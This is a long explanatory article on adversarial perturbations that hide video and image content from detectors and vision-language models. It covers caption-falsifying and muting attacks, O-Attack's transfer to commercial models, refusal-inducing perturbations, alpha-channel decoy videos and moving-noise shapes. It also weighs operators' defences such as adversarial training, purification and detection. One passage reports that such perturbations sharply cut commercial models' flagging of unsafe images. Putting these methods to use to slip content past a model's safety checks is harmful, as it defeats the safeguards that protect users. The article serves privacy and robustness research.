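*MoHallBench* (2026), a test of how accurately video language models describe motion, uses 32 frames per clip because performance usually peaks between 16 and 32. In a ten-minute recording, 32 evenly spaced frames are about 19 seconds apart, so a two-second fall has an 11% chance of appearing in one. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) gives an example in which sparse sampling misses evidence that is plainly visible in the video. Someone trying to protect a recording can't rely on these gaps, because anyone with the recording can cut it into short clips and run the model on each.

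The protector also doesn't know which frames the software will pick, so has to perturb every frame. *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) criticises an earlier attack for perturbing only key frames, because the target model may sample others.

A perturbation hides a pedestrian from a detector by lowering box scores so that the boxes are discarded, but a video language model has no such boxes. Its encoder is usually a different network that may still detect the pedestrian, and the model can also infer much from the surroundings. Perturbations have transferred poorly between detectors and segmentation models, so someone protecting a video will probably need a separate attack on the language model.

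Such an attack can target the answer itself. For a video x and a question q, the probability of an answer R with tokens t₁ to t_r is

$$p(R \mid x, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{r} p(t_k \mid x, q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.35. Lowering each token's probability to 0.5 reduces the answer's probability to 0.001, and raising each to 0.99 increases it to 0.90. The gradient of the answer's probability can be computed back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels.

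### Ramblings and Mutes

*Protecting Your Video Content* describes four perturbations meant to stop models from captioning personal videos without permission. The two called Ramblings cause models to write false captions, and the two called Mutes cause them to write short or empty ones.

- Rambling-F pushes the model's internal features away from those of the original video.
- Rambling-L lowers the probability of the caption that the model gives the original.
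- Mute-S raises the average probability of the ending token over all positions in the answer.
- Mute-N raises the probability of the ending token at the first position, so that the answer is empty.

The loss that Rambling-F raises is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(x')_i - g(x)_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(h(x')_j - h(x)_j\right)^2$$

where x is the original video and x′ the altered one, g gives the n feature values from the visual encoder, and h gives the m values from the language model's last layer. The idea behind Mute-S is easier to see with numbers. If the ending token has a 1% probability at every position, answers average about 100 tokens. At 10%, they average about 10.

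The researchers used projected gradient descent with a budget of 16/255, running 200 steps for the Ramblings and up to 500 for the Mutes. They had full access to three open models: Video-ChatGPT, Video-LLaMA and Video-Vicuna (a variant of Video-LLaMA with a different language model). To save memory, they reduced each video to eight frames at five frames per second, or about 1.6 seconds. The table shows results for 100 videos from one of three collections, when the models were asked "What is this video about?" Caption similarity measures how close the model's caption is to the collection's description.

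| | Video-ChatGPT | Video-LLaMA | Video-Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity, original video | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.757 |
| With random noise | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.764 |
| With Rambling-F | 0.668 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| With Rambling-L | 0.627 | 0.609 | 0.635 |
| Caption length, original video | 30.5 | 203.5 | 32.9 |
| With random noise | 30.2 | 224.2 | 38.3 |
| With Mute-S | 13.6 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
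| With Mute-N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random noise made little difference to the captions' accuracy, so the perturbation's pattern matters, as it does with detectors. The drop in similarity is hard to interpret because the researchers compared it only with results for clean and noisy videos, not with captions of unrelated videos. Their examples are more informative. With Rambling-F, the caption for a video of someone walking in snowy mountains described a woman in a room talking to a man. But the Rambling-L caption for a sailing boat still mentioned sailing and the ocean, and the one for a breakfast bowl mentioned a salad.

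Shortening a caption doesn't necessarily hide much either. With Mute-S, the caption for the boat broke off mid-sentence, but only after mentioning a tourist on a boat at sea. Another broke off after identifying a motorcycle.

Mute-N is meant to make the model return an empty answer, but its success depends heavily on the question. Video-LLaMA always gave an empty answer to the question used to make the perturbation. When asked "What happens in the video?", it gave empty answers 73% of the time, and when asked for a detailed description, only 19%. An improved version, which also varies the question during optimisation, raised these rates to 99% and 68%. Even so, someone who gets an empty answer only has to rephrase the question. The Ramblings remained much more effective across the same three questions.

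The Mutes also need a large perturbation budget. Mute-N produced empty answers for 79% of videos at 8/255, but for only 10% at 4/255. At 16/255, the altered videos have an LPIPS of 0.22–0.25, above the level that Winter and colleagues consider hardly perceptible. Five participants compared ten pairs of videos and rated their similarity in meaning at 4.10–4.36 out of 5 on average. The participants could evidently still follow the videos, but the researchers did not ask them whether they noticed the noise.

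In a black-box test reported in the appendix, the researchers made perturbations on Video-LLaMA and tested them on Video-Vicuna. Caption similarity fell from 0.757 to 0.657 with Rambling-F and 0.668 with Rambling-L, a somewhat smaller drop than with full access. The Mutes shortened captions from 32.9 to about 14 but never produced an empty one. For the Mutes, the researchers also ran Video-Vicuna at each of the 200 steps and kept the shortest caption. Someone protecting a video can't do that without knowing which model will process it. The two models are also closely related.

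Another experiment tested whether the false captions would spoil training data for a video generator. Training on protected videos with their false captions lowered the generator's visual quality score from 60.4 to between 38.0 and 43.6. When the researchers kept the false captions but used the original videos, the score stayed between 60.7 and 62.4. The noise in the frames therefore caused nearly all the loss of visual quality, although this score doesn't measure whether the generated videos match their descriptions.

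### Still images and commercial models

Video-LLaMA and related models are old and small. Most tests on recent commercial models use still images, and these tests show that perturbations can transfer to models whose internals are not public.

In March 2025, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* reported that its method, M-Attack, succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. M-Attack worked much less well on later models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured its success at 29.1% on GPT-5.4, though they may have used a stricter definition of success. If the decline is real, a picture cloaked in 2025 had lost much of its protection by 2026.

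Nie and colleagues' own method, O-Attack, restored the effect in September 2026. It makes a picture resemble a chosen target, such as a market scene, to three freely available CLIP models:

1. It takes several random crops of the altered picture and runs them through the three surrogates, randomly switching off some of each network's units.
2. It compares the features in the last several layers, not just the final one, with those of the target picture and its captions.
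3. It changes the pixels to raise the average similarity, with a penalty for differences between surrogates and crops.

The penalty is meant to improve transfer. Suppose one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three surrogates, and another gives 0.7 on each. Both average 0.7, but the second scores better under the penalty, and it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of two networks.

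The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model's description of the altered picture matched its description of the target. An automatic judge scored the match, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 | O-Attack, 12/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 63.0 | 81.6 |
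| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 67.0 | 80.9 |

The paper's references suggest that the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not their makers' largest models. But Nie and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and more reasoning did not reliably protect the models. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort.

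A model that describes a protected picture as a market could still pick up something about the original, so its answers to specific questions are a better test of the protection. Accuracy on such questions fell from 60.7% to 16.1% across six commercial models, and from 69.6% to 21.9% for GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses, since many questions about pictures have a likely answer.

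*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows similar effects in the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered panda as a dog and mentioned elephants when describing an altered pizza. These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate.

Protecting a video this way is still far from practical. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, so a one-minute clip at 25 frames per second would take about four days. Reusing work between similar frames would reduce that time, but the perturbations would still have to survive video encoding and remain acceptable to viewers when the video plays. Model makers also have a strong reason to fix this vulnerability, because the same perturbations reduced the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 flagged from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that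 Claude Opus 4.8 flagged from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Another approach makes the model refuse to answer. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, perturb images to make a full refusal sentence more likely, such as an apology that the model can't help. Since they don't know what someone will ask, they optimise over fifty varied questions written by a language model. With perturbations limited to 8/255 and full access to the models, six open models refused an average of 86% of questions about the protected images. In longer conversations, one of these models' refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70%.

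A refusal also alerts the operator that something is wrong with the picture, while a plausible false description may go unnoticed. The method requires the model's weights and, for the varied questions, about 46 minutes of computing per image. Shao and colleagues designed it to counter people who scan large numbers of images with free models, and do not address commercial models.

Viewers may not have to accept the altered picture. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) embeds the original in the cloaked image so that it can be restored. Embedding it slightly weakened the protection in tests on BLIP, UniDiffuser and LLaVA, which are much older than the commercial models above.

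### Shapes made of moving noise

The methods described so far need gradients from some model. SpookyBench, a benchmark from *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), instead hides words and shapes in the motion of random dots. People identify them easily, but the models tested could not identify them at all.

To hide a word, a program generates two fields of black and white noise. Inside the letters it shows the first field, sliding one way, and everywhere else the second, sliding the opposite way. A pixel at position (x, y) in frame t has the value

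$$F_t(x,y) = \begin{cases} N_1(x,\; y+vt) & \text{inside the letters} \\ N_2(x,\; y-vt) & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the noise fields and v is the speed. The fields wrap around at the edges. A single frame is just static, but people group dots that move together, so the word appears as soon as the video plays. Visitors to the project page, *Time Blindness* (2026), can pause the clips and watch the content vanish.

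The benchmark has 451 videos: 210 of words, 184 of objects and 57 of moving scenes. Six people identified 98% of them correctly. All 29 models in the paper's table scored 0%, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step about the motion didn't help.

Frame sampling explains part of the gap between people and models. People scored 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10 and 0% at 1, so a model that receives one frame a second lacks the motion that people rely on. But four of the models scored 0% even at 30 frames per second.

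Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two models on up to 1,100 such videos, but both still scored 0% on new ones. V-JEPA 2, a video network, and DINOv3, an image network, couldn't even learn to tell whether a clip contained a hidden shape. The researchers conclude that the models' architecture is at fault. That may be right for these models, but 1,100 videos is a small training set, so the result doesn't rule out that a similar model could learn the skill.

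Software can recover the shapes without being trained. Suppose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is half black and half white at random. If the software shifts the patch in the right direction, all 100 pixels match the next frame, compared with about 50 for a shift in the wrong direction. Repeating this comparison across the frame shows which areas move up and which move down, and the border between them is the outline of the hidden shape.

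Upadhyay and colleagues did something similar with optical flow, a long-established technique for estimating how far each part of a picture has moved between frames. They drew the resulting motion boundaries onto the frames and gave the marked frames to two models again.

| Model | Words | Objects | Moving scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, frames only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, with boundaries | 50.95% | 70.51% | 1.75% | 51.54% |
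| GPT-4o, frames only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, with boundaries | 56.19% | 83.33% | 3.51% | 59.10% |

The moving scenes stayed unreadable because limbs moving in different directions broke up the boundaries. But a simpler method, subtracting one frame from the next, would probably reveal the main object. The program moves the noise only at certain depths, usually where that object is, so the still areas would turn black and the object would remain as a speckled silhouette.

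A model that can run code could write such a program itself. Upadhyay and colleagues gave the models only frames and a prompt, and the newest models they tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their 0% result therefore doesn't show how a later model with programming tools would perform. Video compression might also help such a program, because a codec stores how far blocks of the image have moved, and those records could reveal the hidden outline.

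The method also can't reproduce ordinary footage, because at any moment each point in the picture shows only whether it is inside or outside a shape. It can show a word, a score or the silhouette of someone running, but not a face or the colour of a shirt. Staff on a hospital ward might see that a figure had fallen but not be able to tell which patient it was.

### Two videos in one file

Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, keep the moving scene but show people and software different versions of it. Some video formats store a fourth value for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This value, called alpha, sets how opaque the pixel is, from 0 for transparent to 1 for solid. A player combines the stored colour C with its background colour B:

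$$P = \alpha\, C + (1-\alpha)\, B$$

Many players use a black background, where B is 0, so viewers see αC. Vision software usually drops the alpha value and analyses C alone. Yi and colleagues therefore store a decoy video in C and set alpha to the real video's brightness divided by the decoy's. For example, if a pixel should have a brightness of 0.2 for viewers and 0.8 for the software, C is 0.8 and alpha is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

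Alpha can't exceed 1, so the real video must never be brighter than the decoy. Yi and colleagues compress the real video into brightness values from 0 to 0.4 and the decoy into values from 0.4 to 1, so viewers see a dark picture. The picture is also limited to shades of grey, because the same alpha value applies to all three colours.

The player's background also affects what viewers see. On a mid-grey background (B = 0.5), the example pixel appears at 0.575 instead of 0.2. A neighbouring pixel with the same real brightness but a decoy value of 0.4 appears at 0.45, so the decoy becomes visible. Yi and colleagues list YouTube and Google Drive among the players with grey backgrounds.

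In the paper's tests, the boxes drawn by five object detectors always fitted the decoy best, with an average overlap of 44.1%, compared with 8.2% for the real video. Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with labels, ranked the decoy's label first for 71.56% of 6,660 videos according to the paper's table, or over 90% according to its text. It ranked the real label first for 0.06%. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the decoy in the three examples shown.

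The models never received the real video, so these results don't depend on any weakness in their vision. Anyone analysing the file can recover the real video by first combining each frame with a black background, as a player does. This takes a line or two of code, needs no knowledge of the decoy and gives exactly what viewers see, apart from rounding. Yi and colleagues recommend it as a defence.

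Ordinary distribution can also break the method. The common MP4 format didn't support alpha in the tests. If a platform converts the file and discards alpha, viewers see the decoy too. If it combines the frames with a black background before discarding alpha, the software gets the real video.

### Which method could carry ordinary footage?

Moving noise provides neither the colour that someone watching a football match needs to tell the teams apart nor enough detail to follow the ball. The alpha method could show the match in dim greyscale, but only to viewers with the right video player, and anyone who notices the trick can undo it for every file that uses it.

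Of these approaches, only perturbations leave the match in full colour and work in any player. O-Attack's results suggest that they could mislead even a commercial model whose internals the protector doesn't know. To test that properly, someone would have to alter a whole clip, upload it to a streaming service, and ask a current model many different questions about frames that the protector didn't choose. Viewers would then have to watch the same clip, because O-Attack works best at a budget of 16/255, which may be more noise than they will accept for ninety minutes.

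## Can the operator of the reading system undo the perturbation?

Even if viewers accept that much noise, an operator whose detector stops finding people can retrain it, clean the frames before analysis, look for signs of tampering, or switch to a detector with a mathematical guarantee. Some of these measures require far more resources than others, and some fail against a protector who expects them.

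### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed images with the correct labels. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, \theta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over the training images low under that attack. This is slow because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. With ten gradient steps to find each image's perturbation and one to update the weights, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

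Winter and colleagues used a simpler version in which they computed the perturbed images once, in advance, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 on them. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP after fine-tuning, with the attack settings in brackets.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean images | CAA (30) | EBAD (50) | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| CAA (30) | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
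| EBAD (50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

The mixture in the last row gives the best overall result. EBAD makes the detector mislabel objects, while OSFD also makes it mislocate them, so the detector learns to handle both kinds of error. It loses only 2.8 points on clean images. It also scores 69.6 against CAA, which was not used in training, so the operator doesn't need to know which method the protector used.

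The attacks used in training have to be strong, though. After fine-tuning on EBAD at a setting of 10, the detector scored only 36.9 against OSFD. When only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, the score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while the score on clean images rose by only about two points.

Perturbing the roughly 5,000 training images for the mixture would take about two days on one graphics card at the speeds the researchers measured. The retrained detector runs as fast as the original.

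The researchers apparently computed the test perturbations against the original YOLOv3 and did not recompute them against the retrained versions. A protector who published a video before the operator retrained would be in the same position. In a test of a car's safety, this would be a serious flaw, because an attacker might obtain the new model.

Defences perform much worse when the attack targets the defended model directly. Chen and colleagues applied RobustDet, a defence that changes the detector's architecture as well as its training, to a Faster R-CNN and recomputed the perturbations at 16/255. The defended detector scored 6.2 mAP under attack, against 0.18 for the ordinary one, and its score on clean images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. Better tuning might reduce that loss.

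### Starting from a robust backbone

The operator may be able to avoid some of this training. Most detectors start from a backbone that someone else has trained on a large set of photographs. The operator could choose one trained on perturbed images and add detection layers to it. This should help, because perturbations transfer largely through similarities between backbones.

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that people can use to perturb their photographs before posting them online. A face recognition system that collects these photographs should then fail to identify the same people in unperturbed pictures.

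The researchers ran the tools on photographs of half of 530 celebrities. They then fine-tuned a feature extractor, which plays the same role as a detector's backbone, to recognise each person in both the original and the perturbed versions. Before fine-tuning, the system's error rate in identifying people was 55–77% for those who had used the tools and 8% for those who hadn't. Afterwards, its error rate for users of the tools was no higher than for the average person. The researchers needed only the tools' output, not knowledge of how the tools worked.

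A detector is more complicated because the layers that place and score bounding boxes can have weaknesses of their own. Even with a robust backbone, those layers would probably need some fine-tuning on perturbed images.

### Cleaning the frames first

Purification means processing an image before analysis to remove a perturbation. Compression and resizing sometimes do this by accident, but an operator can choose stronger filters. DiffPure, a widely used method, relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures. It first mixes the image x with random noise n:

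$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,n$$

With a = 0.9, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks only to 7.6, but the added noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels and hides it. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps. Because it was trained on ordinary pictures, it tends to restore the visible scene without the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but the model then replaces more of the original detail with generated detail. A distant pedestrian might still be clear enough to count but have a different face.

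Purification has been tested most thoroughly on tools that artists use. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth perturb pictures so that an image generator trained on them produces poor imitations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested these tools on the work of ten artists. They tried four methods: adding a little noise, DiffPure, adding noise before enlarging the picture with an upscaling model, and a more complex method that requires access to the generator's internals.

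The developers of Glaze had already tested a similar filter, which compressed the picture as a JPEG and then enlarged it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. Adding random noise instead of compressing the picture avoided this, because the upscaler had been trained on noisy images. The team ran a study with online participants to compare the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and concluded that people could easily bypass all three tools. In one case, using a different training program weakened Glaze's protection without any filter.

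Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built *LightShed*, a filter specifically for such tools. It detects whether a picture is protected, learns from public examples what perturbation the tool adds, and removes it. The University of Cambridge reports that it recognised pictures protected by NightShade, another artists' tool, with 99.98% accuracy. An operator may not need a specialised filter. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general image-to-image models can defeat protective perturbations, and warns that the threat may grow as these models improve.

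Protective noise doesn't always disappear so easily. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested noise meant to stop people from turning a photograph into a fake video. It measured how far videos generated from protected photographs differed from those generated from the originals, and compared this difference with a noise floor, the largest difference that would normally arise by chance.

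On 150 photographs chosen to produce a lot of motion, the protection's effect exceeded the floor in only three of 15 combinations of protection and open video generator. Mist's effect on the generator SVD was 14.3, against a floor of 12.0. JPEG compression, H.264 compression and added noise each reduced it to between 11.1 and 11.8, just below the floor. But I2VGuard's effect on the generator Wan stayed between 15.7 and 18.5 after each of these treatments, well above its floor of 13.0. These tests used generators, so they don't show how well the same filters would restore a detector's output.

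With video, the operator can also average neighbouring frames, because they show nearly the same scene. If the noise is new in every frame, aligning and averaging nine frames reduces it to about a third. A pattern that moves with the surfaces in the scene survives averaging better, because aligning the frames also aligns the pattern. Viewers would also prefer this kind of pattern because it is steadier.

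### Recognising a perturbed image

An operator can also try to detect altered images. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, checked whether the detector's labels fit the surroundings. For example, an object labelled as a speed-limit sign beside a zebra crossing might really be a stop sign. For each class, they trained a small network on the usual relations between an object and its surroundings, and flagged objects that didn't fit.

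They report AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen perturbed example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In most of their tests, the AUC was above 0.95.

Chen and colleagues instead compare two models that look at the same frame. One is an object detector, and the other is a segmentation model that outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently. If M is the number of matches, and the models report N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score is

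$$C = \frac{2\,C_1 C_2}{C_1 + C_2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{M}{N_1}, \quad C_2 = \frac{M}{N_2}$$

Suppose the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match. C₁ is then 0.6, C₂ is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean images, but 0.10 when a perturbation targeted the detector and 0.06 when it targeted the segmentation model.

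The best pairs of models had an AUC of 0.999 and processed 20 frames per second. The two models in each of these pairs had similar designs and backbones. Perturbations transferred easily between them but caused different mistakes in each, so their outputs disagreed.

The method is less suited to a perturbation that makes everyone vanish. If neither model detects anyone, the models don't disagree, and the score is undefined because M, N₁ and N₂ are all zero. The attacks in the main tests instead raised the models' whole loss, which tends to produce erratic output. An operator facing a protector would need a separate test for people who disappear, such as checking whether someone vanishes in the middle of a frame.

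Someone who knows the protection tool can train a classifier to recognise its output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for Fawkes and LowKey with photographs of 25 people. On photographs of 20 other people, precision and recall were both 99.8%.

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from VGG16, an older image network, to recognise images with visible patches. The classifiers were 97–100% accurate when training had included the same patch. Features from a vision transformer generalised better to new patches, so the better choice of features depends on whether the operator has already seen the patch.

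Detecting a perturbation doesn't recover what it hides, but it gives the operator a reason to try a filter, switch to a robust model or have a person watch the recording. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that detection could also draw attention, for instance from the police, to the people using the protection.

### A guarantee for very small changes

The evidence for all these defences comes from tests, so a new perturbation might still defeat them. A certified defence has a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result by more than a stated amount.

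Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced the first such defence for object detectors, called median smoothing. It works as follows:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Run a denoising filter and then the detector on every copy.
3. Sort the detected boxes by label and position, so that boxes for the same object line up across the copies.
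4. For each edge of each box, take the median of the 2,000 positions.

The researchers use the median because a few extreme results can shift an average a long way but hardly affect the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 size below r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original results:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

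where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median position of 120 pixels, and those percentiles are 112 and 131. No perturbation within the limit can then move the edge outside that range. A box counts as certified if its label can't change and even the worst combination of edges still gives an IoU of at least 0.5 with the real object. The calculation estimates the percentiles from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with absolute certainty.

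The guaranteed radius is tiny. It is stated for pixel values between 0 and 1, and equals about 92 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 270,000 values of a 300-by-300 image, this allows a change of less than a fifth of a level per value. If the protector changes values by the full 8 levels, the guarantee covers changes to only about 130 of them. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, EBAD's changes at its mildest setting have an average L2 norm of 4,224, about 46 times the guaranteed radius.

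Even this small guarantee requires a large loss of accuracy and a lot of computation. YOLOv3's average precision on clean images fell from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the certified score was only 4.2%. Actual robustness within the radius is probably better than the certified score, since one tested attack lowered recall by just 1.1%. But at 25 frames per second, the method needs 50,000 detector runs every second. It poses little threat to a protector who uses an ordinary perturbation budget.

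### Perturbations that withstand a defence

Some perturbations keep much of their effect after a defence. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents CamoShift, an attack on detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. It adds a patch that looks like rust, dried mud or another natural surface, and shifts the object's position in the infrared image so that the two views no longer match.

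The patch was made using one detector, COMO, and tested on another, YOLOv8, with drone pictures of vehicles. An attack counted as successful only if YOLOv8 found the vehicle at neither its real position nor its shifted one.

| Defence | Success rate of CamoShift |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Adversarial training | 52.1% |
| Denoising of internal features | 73.3% |
| Purification of the input | 74.5% |

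Adversarial training removed about a third of the attack's success, and the two filters removed much less. The filters' weaker result is plausible because such filters mainly target faint noise, while a patch is a large, visible change and a shifted vehicle isn't noise. The paper's main text gives no settings for the defences, so stronger versions might do better.

CamoShift also benefits from a digital edit that a real patch would lack. A program cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the hole and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away. Zhu and colleagues compare this shift to the mismatch that can arise when two cameras record a moving scene at slightly different times, but someone who puts a patch on a car can't control that mismatch. In a test on COMO, adding the shift raised the success rate from 44.2% to 60.2%, so the printed patch alone would probably succeed much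 less often.

A protector can also plan for a specific defence, which is called an adaptive attack. If the operator filters frames before analysis, the protector can include the filter in the optimisation, much as designers of printed patterns include angles and lighting. If the filter is a diffusion model, this takes a lot of computation because the gradient has to pass back through many steps. The protector also has to know or guess which filter the operator uses.

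Chen and colleagues tested their own method against an adaptive attack. When the attack fooled both models, the consistency score was 0.34. Adding a term that rewards agreement between the models raised the score to 0.52, and both models still performed very poorly, at 1.2 and 2.7 mAP. The detection method's AUC remained at 0.95 even when the agreement term had nearly all the weight. This is a good result, though the researchers acknowledge that a better agreement term might weaken the defence further.

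Adapting a protection can also restore it after a filter has defeated it. After Hönig and colleagues disclosed their methods to the developers of Glaze, the developers released version 2.1, which protects against those specific methods. But the new version can only help pictures that artists publish after its release, because anyone who has already downloaded a picture keeps a copy with the old protection.

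### The protector moves first

Once a protector publishes a video, the perturbation in every downloaded copy is fixed, but the operator can keep trying new models and filters. If each new system independently has a 20% chance of reading the video, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. The true figure would probably be lower because real systems share weaknesses, but the operator keeps any information that earlier systems have read from the video.

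Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this argument about face cloaking, where the operator can benefit from moving second in two ways. The operator can run the public cloaking tool and train a model to resist it, as in their experiment with the feature extractor. The operator can also wait for better models and apply them to old photographs, without knowing anything about the cloaking tool.

Their evidence that an operator can defeat the perturbation by waiting for newer models is mixed. The updated version of Fawkes, from April 2021, caused errors on every test picture with the model it targeted, but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces. CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. These failures are clearer evidence that the perturbations transfer poorly to a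 different model than that they lose effect over time.

In another experiment, they used four classifiers that were among the best in 2015 to make perturbations. These worked well on other models from that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

Newer attacks may last longer. The perturbations that Liang and Pun made using a small detector from 2020 still disabled YOLOv12, which is several generations newer. But those models hadn't been trained to resist the attack, and someone with a stored recording has time to train one that can.

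An update doesn't protect earlier files either. When half of someone's photographs carried the old version of Fawkes and half the new one, the system that the new version targeted made errors only 6% of the time, because it could recognise the person from the photographs with the weaker protection. Even a single unprotected photograph greatly reduced the others' protection. Similarly, a hospital that improves its perturbation can't protect the recordings it has already released, which may show the same patients and staff.

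Robust models often make more mistakes on ordinary images, which might discourage operators from using them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided most of these extra mistakes by running an accurate model, MagFace, first and a robust one only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of clean images needed both models. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone and still resisted the cloaking tools. Someone searching old video could also run both models on every frame and check everyone either one finds.

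### Live video that nobody keeps

If the operator must read a live stream immediately and keeps no copy, they have to choose a model before the frames arrive, while the protector can change the perturbation for every broadcast. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this kind of evasion favours the person trying to avoid recognition, unlike the cloaking of photographs that a company collects and keeps.

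Live reading also rules out the slowest defences. If a detector takes 10 milliseconds per run, median smoothing takes 20 seconds per frame. Diffusion models run several times on each image and may fall behind a full-speed stream, though an operator who needs only one frame a second has much more time. Adversarial training doesn't slow live reading because all the extra work happens in advance. The consistency check by Chen and colleagues is nearly fast enough for ordinary video.

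The protector also faces time limits and may have to use a ready-made pattern. An operator who knows the pattern can prepare for it. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images with the universal pattern from Phantom Sponges, which raised the model's score on images with that pattern from 63.7 to 73.0, close to its score of 75.8 on clean images.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a perturbation tool with secret random settings for each user could stop an operator from learning to resist it, though designing one is still an open problem. They add that such a tool would remain vulnerable to an operator who waits for better models. Waiting doesn't help if nobody recorded the stream, so secret settings would be more valuable for unrecorded streams than for published photographs.

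However, the protector usually doesn't find out whether the perturbation worked. If an operator silently reads every broadcast, nothing prompts the protector to change the method. The operator can often learn more, for example by having staff watch part of the stream and comparing what they see with the detector's output. The operator can then adjust the model before the next broadcast, even without storing the video.

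The protector also can't make the operator delete anything. At 2.3 megabits per second, a plausible rate for surveillance video, an hour takes up about one gigabyte, so recording a stream takes little storage. A stream is safe from later models only if no recipient is both able and willing to keep it.

How much a recording matters depends on how long the information stays valuable. Someone who wants to bet on a football match before the odds change has to detect a goal within seconds and gains nothing by reading the video a month later, so delaying them could be enough. Hospital video can still reveal who was a patient many years after it was recorded, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A perturbation that works only on the day of the broadcast therefore gives hospital video little protection if anyone keeps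 a copy.

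## How does this protection compare with encryption, redaction and access control?

A hospital can try to keep outsiders from getting a readable copy of a video, rather than rely on perturbations to defeat every model that might process it. Encryption, redaction and local processing do this in different ways, and some also hide the picture from the people who need to watch it.

### A camera on a hospital ward

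Suppose nurses use a ward camera to check on patients from another room. A cloud company stores the video and sends it to the nurses' screens, but the hospital doesn't want the company to analyse it.

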